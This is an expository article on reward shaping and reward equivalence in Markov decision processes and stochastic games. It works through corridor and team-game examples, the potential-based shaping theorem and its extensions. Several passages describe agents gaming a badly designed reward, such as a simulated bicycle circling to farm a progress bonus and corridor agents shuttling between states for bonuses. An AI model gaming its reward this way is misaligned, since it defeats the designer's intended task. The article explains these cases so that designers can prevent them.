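# Reward shaping and reward equivalence in fully observable Markov decision processes and stochastic games: what an equivalent reward changes for learning

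## Decision processes, games and what it means to learn from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A designer writes the reward. The reward that states a task most faithfully is often hard to learn from because it arrives rarely or late, so designers add further rewards to it or replace it. This practice is called reward shaping. Two rewards are equivalent when some stated object, such as the best behaviour, is the same under both. Even when two rewards have the same best behaviour, how they affect an agent still searching for it is a separate question, which is harder to answer when several agents learn at the same time and each sees everything the others do.

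### One agent

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability T(s' | s, a) of moving to state s' after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s') for each such move, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. On every step the agent sees the state and picks an action, and the environment then draws the next state and gives the reward. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, what happens next does not depend on earlier history. By convention, a process that reaches a terminal state stays there forever and receives reward 0, so a terminal state has value 0. This convention becomes important when extra rewards are added.

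A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent aims to maximize the expected return. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) interpret γ either as a weight on later rewards or as the probability that the process continues after each step. Under both interpretations γ is part of the task, and they warn against treating it as a setting of the algorithm.

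Most of what follows rests on three functions:

V^π(s) = the expected return from state s under policy π

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s')]

Adv^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

V is the value function. Q, the action-value function or Q-function, is the expected return from taking action a once and following π afterwards. The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

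An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its value function V∗ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

V∗(s) = max_a Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV∗(s')],

which has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The optimal policy need not be unique. If two actions tie for the maximum, any mixture of them is optimal too, and for this reason results on equivalence speak of the set of optimal policies. Under an optimal policy no action has a positive advantage, and the best actions have an advantage of zero.

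### A corridor

In a small example, five cells lie in a row, numbered as states 0 to 4. The action "right" moves the agent to the next cell and "left" moves it to the previous one, except in state 0, where "left" leaves it in place. Entering state 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

We can compute the values by working backwards from the goal. From state 3, "right" gives a reward of 1 and no reward can follow it. A detour would only delay the same reward, so V∗(3) = 1. From state 2, the best move gives no reward and leads to state 3, so V∗(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The same calculation gives V∗(1) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and V∗(0) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

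| State | V∗ | Q∗ of "right" | Q∗ of "left" | Advantage of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | −0.0729 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.6561 | −0.1539 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

A wrong move delays the agent by two steps in every state except state 0, where it delays the agent by one, which is why the figure in the first row is small. Only one move has a nonzero reward, but the Q-values for right and left differ in every cell. Almost all the information about which way to move is therefore in the value function, which the agent has to learn.

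Back-substitution is enough here because the moves never fail. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a three-cell corridor in which a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The middle cell's value V then appears on both sides of its equation, V = 0.8 + 0.18V, which gives V ≈ 0.9756.

### Three ways for one agent to learn

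Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action. After a move from s to s' with reward r, it compares the old estimate with what the move suggests:

error = r + γ max_a' Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

It then adds α times this error to the single entry Q(s, a), where α is the learning rate. It needs neither T nor R, only samples. The estimates converge to Q∗ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks slowly enough. Suppose that in the corridor the table starts at zero and α = 1. The first run to reach the goal changes one entry: "right" in state 3 becomes 1. If later runs go straight to the goal, the second sets "right" in state 2 to 0.9, the third reaches state 1, and only the fourth brings 0.729 to state 0.

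Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. After a batch of experience, they shift the parameters to make each action taken more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Many versions use an estimate of the advantage instead of the raw return. Subtracting a quantity from the return that depends on the state but not on the action leaves the average update unchanged and can make it much less noisy.

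A model-based learner uses its experience to estimate T and R, then plans with the estimates. The simplest planner, value iteration, repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation to all states until the values stop changing. Albrecht and colleagues note that this kind of planning requires the complete model, so the result depends on how good the estimates are. In the corridor, an agent that knows moves never fail needs to see each of the eight state-action pairs only once. Four sweeps of value iteration then produce the whole table above, with no further experience. The reward is as delayed as it was for Q-learning, but handling the delay now takes more computation rather than more trials.

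### Why designers add rewards

The agent has to find the goal before any of this can happen. If it chooses left or right at random, starting from state 0, it takes 20 steps on average. With the goal in state n, the average is n(n + 1) steps, so a corridor of fifty moves takes 2,550. When the reward is sparse, as it is here, every reward is zero until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent can't tell from the rewards which direction was better.

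Delayed rewards also make learning harder, because the agent must work out which of its earlier actions earned the reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) gives the example of soccer, where a player receives credit or punishment only after a goal, at the end of a long sequence of actions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds two other problems: rewards given for a whole run without identifying the decisions that helped, and rewards that only roughly match what the designer wanted. The natural remedy is to give the agent intermediate rewards. The best-studied form, potential-based shaping, bases these on the change in a score that the designer assigns to each state.

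### Several agents

A stochastic game, or Markov game, extends the MDP to several agents. The agents choose their actions simultaneously, forming a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), which affects both the next state and each agent's reward Rᵢ(s, a, s'). In a team game, all agents have the same reward. In a two-agent zero-sum game, the two rewards always sum to zero. A general-sum game has no such restriction. A stochastic game with one agent is an MDP.

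Agent i's value now depends on everyone's policy, so an optimal policy for agent i alone no longer makes sense. A best response takes its place: a policy that gives agent i the highest value while the others keep theirs fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest:

Vᵢ(s, πᵢ∗, π₋ᵢ∗) ≥ Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ∗) for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ,

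where π₋ᵢ∗ stands for the policies of all agents but i.

If the other agents' policies stay fixed and depend only on the current state, the game reduces exactly to an ordinary MDP for agent i. The transition probabilities of this MDP are those of the game, averaged over the other agents' actions. Garrido-Merchán shows that its optimal policies are precisely agent i's best responses. When all the agents learn at once, each agent's MDP changes whenever another agent changes its policy, so convergence guarantees for single-agent Q-learning no longer apply.

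The second example is a team game with a single state. Two agents each choose A or B, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 6 |

(A, A) is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone reduces its reward from 10 to 0. (B, B) is also an equilibrium, since switching alone reduces the reward from 6 to 0. The two mismatched cells are not equilibria, because either agent can improve on 0 by matching its partner. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent plays A with probability 3/8 and the expected reward is 3.75. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not exclude (B, B) for having a lower reward than (A, A). *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses a game of the same form to point out that only one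 of its two pure equilibria is optimal.

### What full observation grants

In a fully observable game, every agent sees the current state and, after each step, the joint action just taken. Albrecht and colleagues include this in their definition of a stochastic game, in which all agents observe the whole history of states and joint actions and their policies may depend on it. They contrast such games with robot soccer, where a player may see the entire field but still have to infer from the ball's path that two opponents meant to pass.

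Full observation does not tell an agent the transition probabilities, the reward function or the other agents' policies. The agent must estimate the transition probabilities or do without them, and it learns the reward for a transition by making that transition. Other agents' past actions provide evidence about their policies. Game theorists commonly make the much stronger assumption that every player knows all the components of the game, which Albrecht and colleagues consider infeasible for most real applications.

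Full observation also does not include the other agents' rewards. In a team game, an agent that knows it is on a team knows the others' rewards from its own, because all agents receive the same reward. In a general-sum game, an agent cannot read the others' rewards off its own, and it can watch its partner choose B repeatedly without seeing what reward the partner received.

### Learning alone or over joint actions

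Claus and Boutilier distinguished two ways of applying Q-learning when other agents are present. One is the independent learner, which records its own actions and rewards, keeps values only for its own actions, and does not need to observe what the others do. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) lists scalability, robustness and faster convergence among the possible advantages of this approach. However, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that when the same action in the same state yields different rewards because another agent acted differently, an independent learner can only attribute the difference to randomness in the environment.

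A joint-action learner records the agents' joint action and keeps a value for each possible one. To choose its own action, it also needs to estimate what the other agents will do, which Claus and Boutilier do from the frequencies of those agents' past actions. The expected value of action aᵢ is the average of Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over the others' actions a₋ᵢ, weighted by those frequencies. Claus and Boutilier defined independent and joint-action learners for games without states, but *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the definitions carry over to tasks with states. With ten agents and two actions each, a joint-action learner's table has 1,024 entries per state, compared with two for an independent learner.

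In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, joint-action learners did only somewhat better than independent learners, despite their larger table. The game had a reward of 10 for either of two matching pairs, and results were averaged over 100 trials. The team game above shows why the difference was small. If the partner plays A and B equally often, an independent learner's estimates settle at 5 for A and 3 for B. A joint-action learner stores 10, 0, 0 and 6, averages them using its estimate of how often the partner plays each action, and also gets 5 and 3. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that, with deep networks, independent learners often remain competitive.

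Averaging favours the better equilibrium here, but not in every game. Garrido-Merchán describes a three-action team game with rewards of 10, 6 and 4 for the three matching pairs and −20 when one agent picks the first action and the other picks the second. Against a partner exploring at random, the actions have expected rewards of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, and independent learners end up at the equilibrium with a reward of 4. A joint-action learner records the reward of 10 in its table, but still avoids the first action if it chooses by average reward.

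### Three questions about a new reward

Suppose a designer replaces a task's reward R with R'. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two questions about this change, and a third is also relevant.

A reward change meant to help an agent learn can also change the solution. If the corridor agent receives an extra 0.5 for every move to the right, then from state 3 it does better to shuttle between states 2 and 3 forever, which is worth about 2.37, than to finish for 1.5. Bahrpeyma recalls a learner on a simulated bicycle that circled repeatedly to collect its progress bonus instead of riding to the goal. In a game, whether the solution stays the same also depends on which solution is meant. Changing the reward for (B, B) from 6 to −1 leaves (A, A) as the best joint action but removes one of the two pure equilibria.

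Another question is whether the agent needs less experience. This is measured by sample complexity, the number of steps or trials the learner needs to reach a policy of a stated quality. The answer depends on the learner as much as on the reward. A bonus that saves a Q-learner many runs in the corridor does not help a model-based learner that has already seen all eight moves. Bahrpeyma finds the theory on this question more limited than on the first, and tied to particular constructions.

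One question about a new reward signal is whether it gives the agents information they lacked. A designer who rewards nearness to state 4 reveals where the goal is. This is new information to an agent that has never reached the goal, but not to one that could compute V∗ from what it already has. The same question applies to difference rewards, which are the team reward minus what the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action. An agent that sees the joint action and knows the team reward function may be able to compute this difference itself.

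A change to the reward can affect learning and the optimal policies differently. Doubling the corridor's reward keeps every optimal policy, but it tells the agent nothing new about where the goal is. A Q-learner that starts from a table of zeros and takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random actions, makes exactly the same choices as before. The bonus of 0.5 per move points the agent in the right direction from the first step, but the policy that is optimal with the bonus is not optimal for the original reward.

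## Building an equivalent reward for one agent

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal but, as they put it, "did not punish it for driving away from it". Instead of riding to the goal, the agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

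*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a short row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. A step forward and a step back therefore total −2. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward raises that total to 1, so an agent that repeats the round trip long enough collects more than the goal's reward. Subtracting 3 for each step back returns the total to −2. This is the same as giving the states scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in the agent's score to each reward.

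### The theorem and two proofs

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this cure works in every MDP. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. Any policy that is optimal for R + F is then optimal for R, and the reverse holds too. Φ can be a good guess about the task or a terrible one. The designer may also multiply the whole reward by a positive constant.

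One proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of N steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. In a run that never ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return from that state, so the whole ranking of policies from there does not change.

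The other proof works on the Q-function. We take the Bellman equation for Q∗, subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_a' (Q∗(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

This is the Bellman optimality equation of the shaped MDP, with Q∗ − Φ in place of its Q-function. Since that equation has only one solution, the shaped Q-function is

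Q'∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s).

In any state, every action's value drops by the same amount, so the best action is still the best. Klassen notes that the value of any fixed policy also drops by this amount. Advantages therefore do not change, and a policy that falls short of the optimum by 0.1 in the original task also falls short by 0.1 in the shaped one.

Before reinforcement learning researchers took up this result, Porteus established a similar one in operations research in 1975 under the name "transformation method", according to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025). Porteus also described changes to the transition probabilities that keep the optimal policy.

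### The corridor with a distance potential

In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the number of steps left to the goal, which is −4, −3, −2 and −1 for states 0 to 3, and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.9, moving right from state 0 adds 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and moving left from state 3 adds 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8.

| State | Φ | F for "right" | F for "left" | Q'∗ of "right" | Q'∗ of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
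| 0 | −4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 4.729 | 4.6561 |
| 1 | −3 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 3.81 | 3.6561 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 2.9 | 2.729 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.8 | 2 | 1.81 |

The gap between the last two columns is the same in every row as it was without shaping.

In state 0, "left" leaves the agent where it is and still adds 0.4, so an agent that walks into the wall forever collects 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4 from shaping. An agent that goes straight to the goal also collects exactly 4 from shaping, plus the 0.729 that the task itself is worth. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. Single moves around a loop can have positive shaping rewards, but looping never earns more from shaping than any other policy does.

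A flat bonus b for each move to the right does not balance out this way. From state 3, shuttling forever is worth 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) and finishing is worth 1 + b. Shuttling is therefore worth more when b exceeds 0.19/0.71, or about 0.27, and the earlier bonus of 0.5 is well above that.

Klassen points out that setting the potential Φ to V∗ would make every optimal value in the shaped task zero, so an estimate of V∗ is a sensible choice of potential. Ng and colleagues built two such estimates for grid worlds in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes as intended with probability 0.8. For a plain grid, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since an attempted step makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress. For a grid where the agent must first visit four flags in order, they used −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t is an estimate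 of the length of the trip. Both potentials sped up learning in their experiments.

### Why no other form is safe in every MDP

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any F that is not potential-based, they constructed an MDP in which a policy that is suboptimal under the original reward becomes optimal when F is added.

Suppose first that F depends on the action. Then in some state, actions a and b can lead to the same next state, but F is larger for a by an amount Δ. We can build an MDP where both actions lead there with certainty and b's task reward is Δ/2 higher than a's. Action b is better by Δ/2 without shaping, but adding F makes a better by Δ/2.

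Now suppose that F depends only on the two states. Let e be an end state, and define Φ(s) = −F(s, e). If F does not have the potential form, then for some pair of states s₁ and s₂ the quantity

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, e) − F(s₁, e)

is not zero. We build an MDP where the agent in s₁ can go straight to e or go there through s₂. Δ is the extra shaping reward for the detour. If the direct route has a task reward of Δ/2 and nothing else has any, then a positive Δ makes the direct route better in the original task and the detour better in the shaped one. A negative Δ reverses both preferences. Either way the optimal policy changes.

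In both cases we chose the transitions and the task reward after seeing F. The phrase "for all transition functions" in the theorem allows this choice, so the potential form is the only one that is safe for a designer who knows nothing about how the states connect. The course notes *Inverse RL* also let the transition function be arbitrary. *Reward Shaping* reports that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 from weaker assumptions about the transitions.

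The theorem allows other bonuses to be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.2 for each move to the right is not potential-based, but it is below the threshold of 0.27, so "right" remains optimal everywhere. If the goal's reward falls from 1 to 0.5, however, the threshold falls to about 0.13, and the same bonus traps the agent. Someone who knows the transitions and rewards well enough can use such bonuses safely, but needs to check them for each task.

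### When runs end

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N) at the end of a run. This term vanishes in an endless run but remains in one that stops, and the agent can influence when and where a run stops. Grzes (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term can change the optimal policy.

The problem arises even with a constant potential. Suppose Φ = −2 in every cell of the corridor, including the goal. Every move then adds 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 to the reward. From state 3, finishing is worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, because the rewards stop at the goal. Wandering forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent avoids the goal. If the designer sets the goal's potential to 0 and leaves the rest at −2, the last move adds 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0.2. Finishing is then worth 3, which is more than the 2 from wandering forever.

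A time limit causes the same problem in states that are not terminal. Suppose each run starts in state 0 and stops after three moves. The goal is four moves away, so every policy has a return of 0 and is optimal. With the distance potential, the shaped return keeps a leftover term of 0.729 × (−1) if the run stops in state 3, and 0.729 × (−4) if it stops in state 0. Only the policy of always moving right is now optimal, so the shaped task is no longer equivalent to the original, although the designer may be happy with that policy.

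Grzes's remedy is to set the potential to zero at the last step of a run, whenever the run ends and whatever state the agent is in. For tasks with a fixed horizon, *Reward Shaping* instead keeps the potential of the last state but subtracts it from the final reward. Both versions give the same return.

The remedy applies only where the task really ends. If a designer cuts training runs short for convenience and the learner estimates the value of the state where a run stopped, that state should keep its usual potential, because the learner's estimate of the shaped value already includes −Φ(s_N), which cancels that potential.

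### When the discounts differ

The shaping reward must use the same γ as the agent. Suppose Φ(2) = 10, every other state has a potential of 0, and the shaping reward uses γ = 0.9. Entering state 2 adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it subtracts 10. For an agent that also discounts by 0.9, a visit is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, as it should be. If the agent discounts by 0.5, the visit is worth 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4.

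Each entry into state 2 therefore adds an extra reward of 4. From state 3, moving back and forth between states 3 and 2 forever is worth 4 / (1 − 0.25), or about 5.33, while finishing is worth 1. In general, a mismatch adds (γ_F − γ)Φ(s') to the reward for every move, where γ_F is the discount in the shaping reward. A designer who leaves out the discount and adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) makes the same mistake with γ_F = 1. At γ = 0.9, each entry into state 2 then adds 1, and moving back and forth is again worth more than finishing. Albrecht and colleagues advise against adjusting γ to make training run better, but anyone who does so also has to recompute the shaping reward with the new γ.

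### Potentials over actions and over time

Advice often concerns actions: turn right here, don't brake there. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of state and action, with

F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The sum still telescopes, but the shift is now Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another. If the corridor's designer gives "right" a potential of 1 and "left" a potential of 0, the value of "right" in state 3 falls from 1 to 0 and the value of "left" stays at 0.81. An agent that picks the higher number does the opposite of what the designer advised. To recover the original optimal policy, it must choose the action with the highest Q' + Φ. The advice has to enter through the agent's choice of action as well as through the reward, so this is more than a replacement of the reward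 function.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential over states can change during training. The shaping reward for a move at time t is

F_t(s, s') = γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s).

The agent arrives in s' and leaves it at the same time step, t + 1, so Φ_{t+1}(s') is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the two cancel as before. The shaping terms sum to −Φ₀(s₀), provided the potentials stay bounded and are zero at the end of a run. Devlin and Kudenko also extended the result to several agents.

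Bahrpeyma's review describes limits on how widely this applies. If the potential changes on a fixed schedule, adding time to the state makes the shaped task an ordinary MDP. If the potential comes from the learner's own value estimates, the state would have to include those estimates too, and a guarantee about that enlarged process does not automatically apply to the original one.

### Arbitrary advice and a mistaken proof

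Many people find it easier to reward good moves directly than to write down a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such reward into a potential. Given an expert's reward E(s, a), the agent learns a potential Φ(s, a) alongside its Q-values, as the value function for the reward −E. The shaping reward is then γΦ_{t+1}(s', a') − Φ_t(s, a).

This does eventually give the agent the advice. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) equals E(s, a) on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the method also would not change the optimal policy. By their calculation, it shifted the Q-values by the initial potential Φ₀, so starting Φ at zero would remove the shift.

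Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in that argument in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The shift at time t is the current potential Φ_t, which equals Φ₀ only for the first move. The rearranged equation above shows that an agent ignoring the shift ends up maximizing R + E, where E can be anything.

They tested this in a grid of four cells, with an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues did not converge to the optimal policy, and starting with more exploration did not help. When the agent added Φ_t back before choosing its actions, it did converge. But with a good expert, one that rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potentials grew more negative during training. The correction used the latest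 potential, while the rewards behind the Q-values had used earlier ones, and this difference made the agent less likely to choose the moves that the expert recommended.

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed policy invariant explicit shaping, which uses the advice to choose actions instead of adding it to the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone, learns Φ separately, and picks the action with the highest Q − ξΦ, where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0. It reached the optimal policy even with the bad expert's advice, and with the good expert's advice it learned faster than an agent without advice, including on a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers tuned how long the advice lasted to its quality. In the four-cell grid, the best setting for good advice made it fade ten times as slowly as the best setting for bad advice. A designer who does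 not know whether the advice is good would have to guess how quickly it should fade.

### Making exploration bonuses safe

Another kind of added reward, called intrinsic motivation, encourages exploration. A simple version gives the agent α/n for entering a state for the nth time, so new states earn more than familiar ones. These rewards depend on the agent's history, so no function Φ(s) of the current state can produce them, and they can change the optimal policy. For example, an agent may put off reaching the goal to collect a few more bonuses.

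Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, noticed that any bonus is already a difference of potentials. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the run. The bonus at step t is then U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is the potential form with Φ_t = −U_t. The designer does not need to know U_t to use this. What fails is the condition at the end of the run, because the total still depends on the agent's actions. Their first method gives the bonuses as usual and takes them all back on the last step:

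last shaping reward = −Σ_n γⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺ F_n, summed over the bonuses F_n from the first step to the one before the last.

The negative power of γ scales each bonus up to offset the discounting since the agent received it, so the discounted total is zero. Generalized reward matching is a more general method that can take back each bonus earlier, for instance after ten steps. Both methods require that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. This rules out empowerment, a bonus for reaching states where the agent's future actions have a large effect.

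The test used a small maze where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, seeing only part of the maze. In the setting with the largest bonus, an agent with the plain bonus settled at 62 steps per run, and one whose bonuses were taken back after ten steps settled at 38. The agent hardly ever reached the goal when it had no bonus, or when it received the plain bonus and lost it all on the last step. Subtracting the average bonus from each step fixed the last-step version, and that agent settled at 51 steps. The safe versions all have the same optimal policies in theory, but the agent did not learn equally well with them.

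In longer tasks the scaling is a serious problem. With γ = 0.99 and a run of 1,000 steps, the final deduction is about 23,000 times the discounted sum of the bonuses. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are rare. Their baseline was a bonus for unfamiliar states with no safety correction. The agent that lost its bonuses on the last step never scored a point, though they ran each version of this method only once. The agent that lost each bonus after one step did better, but still worse than the baseline. They also adapted the method of Behboudian and colleagues by fading out the exploration bonus. That agent did well at first, but declined as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

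ADOPS adjusts a bonus only when it would change which actions look better than the current policy. The learner keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy for the task but looks better once bonuses count, ADOPS reduces the bonus just enough that the action no longer looks better. If an action is at least as good as the current policy for the task but looks worse with bonuses, ADOPS increases its bonus.

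In the corridor, suppose the policy is to go right everywhere and each move to the right earns a bonus of 0.5. In state 3, this policy is worth 1 for the task and 0.5 in bonuses, or 1.5 in total. Moving left first is worth 0.81 for the task, and the two moves to the right that follow are worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 in bonuses, for a total of 1.665. ADOPS therefore subtracts slightly more than 0.165 from the reward for moving left, so that the total for moving left falls just below 1.5.

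The corrected reward need not have the potential form that the earlier methods use. This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, because the correction depends on the task's values, and the theorem concerns a shaping reward fixed without knowledge of them. The proof of the guarantee assumes accurate values and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. In practice, neural networks estimate the values, and their estimates are poor early in training. If the estimates rank the actions wrongly for the task, the correction pushes the agent toward the worse one. Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually, and its improvement over the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Every version of ADOPS they tested outperformed the earlier safe methods.

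### Replay buffers and learned potentials

Many deep learning systems store past moves and their rewards in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. This lets them reuse experience, but it causes problems when the potential changes during training. The result for time-varying potentials assumes that the number added when the agent enters a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves, and Bahrpeyma describes how a replay buffer can violate this assumption.

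Suppose all potentials in the corridor start at 0, and the agent stores some moves between states 2 and 3. Later the designer's model raises Φ(2) to 1. If the system updates the arrival part of each stored reward but keeps the old departure part, every stored move into state 2 adds 0.9 and every stored move out of it still subtracts 0. A learner trained on these samples values shuttling between the two states at 0.9 / 0.19, or about 4.7, when the goal is worth 1. This is the same problem as the bicycle riding in circles, even though each potential was harmless on its own.

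A system can instead recompute both parts with the current potential. Entering state 2 then adds 0.9 and leaving it subtracts 1, and the two cancel after discounting. Between updates of the potential, the learner faces an ordinary shaped task with a fixed potential, so the 1999 theorem applies. Each update creates a new task with the same optimal policies but different Q-values, so the learner's targets move at every update.

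The system can also store the two potentials that applied when the agent made the move. This preserves the reward the agent received, and the potential terms cancel along the original run. They may not cancel in a random batch, which can combine a recent move into state 2, stored when that state's potential was 1, with an old move out of it, stored when the potential was 0. A learner whose values depend only on the state cannot distinguish between these stages of training.

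This is now a practical question because models can supply the potentials. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a model that handles images and text pairs of images from a robot task and ask which image is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from the answers, and this score serves as the potential. They set the potential to zero in terminal states and keep it below 0.9 elsewhere, so that reaching the goal, which is worth 1, always gives a positive reward. Each time they retrain the score, they recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer. They cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for the claim that the optimal policies stay the same.

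Bahrpeyma disputes that use of the theorem and finds the published description unclear about whether both parts of each reward are updated. Müller and Kudenko's algorithm recomputes "shaping rewards" with the updated model, which most naturally means that it updates both parts. On that reading, every stage of training has the right optimal policies, but this follows from applying the 1999 theorem separately at each stage. Neither theorem shows that a learner will converge while the potential keeps changing.

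Bahrpeyma suggests keeping the potential fixed for a period and emptying or reweighting the buffer when the potential changes, though this discards useful experience. Changing the potential slowly limits the errors but does not remove them. Learners that train only on fresh experience avoid the storage problem, but their targets still change with the potential. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options.

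## Checking whether two rewards are equivalent, and in which sense

The methods described so far start from one reward and build an equivalent one. Often both rewards already exist, because someone has rewritten a reward by hand or a program has learned one from people's judgements, and a designer has to decide whether the new one can replace the original. The size of the numerical difference between them doesn't settle this. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a large multiple of it differ greatly but rank all policies the same way, while a tiny reward and its negative differ only slightly but rank policies in opposite ways.

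The designer could train an agent on the new reward and score the result under the old one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and points out that a low score may be due to the training algorithm, while a high score applies only to the environment used in the test. Comparing the rewards directly avoids both problems, but the designer first has to choose what should stay the same when the new reward replaces the old one.

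### From the same returns to the same best policies

Two rewards are equivalent in the strictest sense if they give every run the same return. A looser sense requires only that they rank all policies the same way by expected return, and a still looser one requires only that they have the same set of optimal policies. Each kind of equivalence can hold in just one environment, or in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, whatever the transition probabilities and starting states.

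*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward preserve which objects derived from it. The table combines these results with a later theorem by Skalse and Abate on policy ranking and with the 1999 shaping theorem.

| What stays the same | Changes allowed in one environment | Changes allowed in every environment |
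|---|---|---|
| The return of every run | Shaping with Φ = 0 in all starting states; any change to moves that never happen | None |
| The ranking of all policies | Shaping with any Φ; positive scaling; redistribution over next states | Shaping with any Φ; positive scaling |
| The set of optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving change | Shaping with any Φ; positive scaling |

If runs in the corridor always start in state 0, any potential with Φ(0) = 0 leaves the returns unchanged, because shaping shifts them only by −Φ(0). The distance potential adds 4 to every return, and doubling the reward doubles every return, so both preserve the ranking of the returns but not their values.

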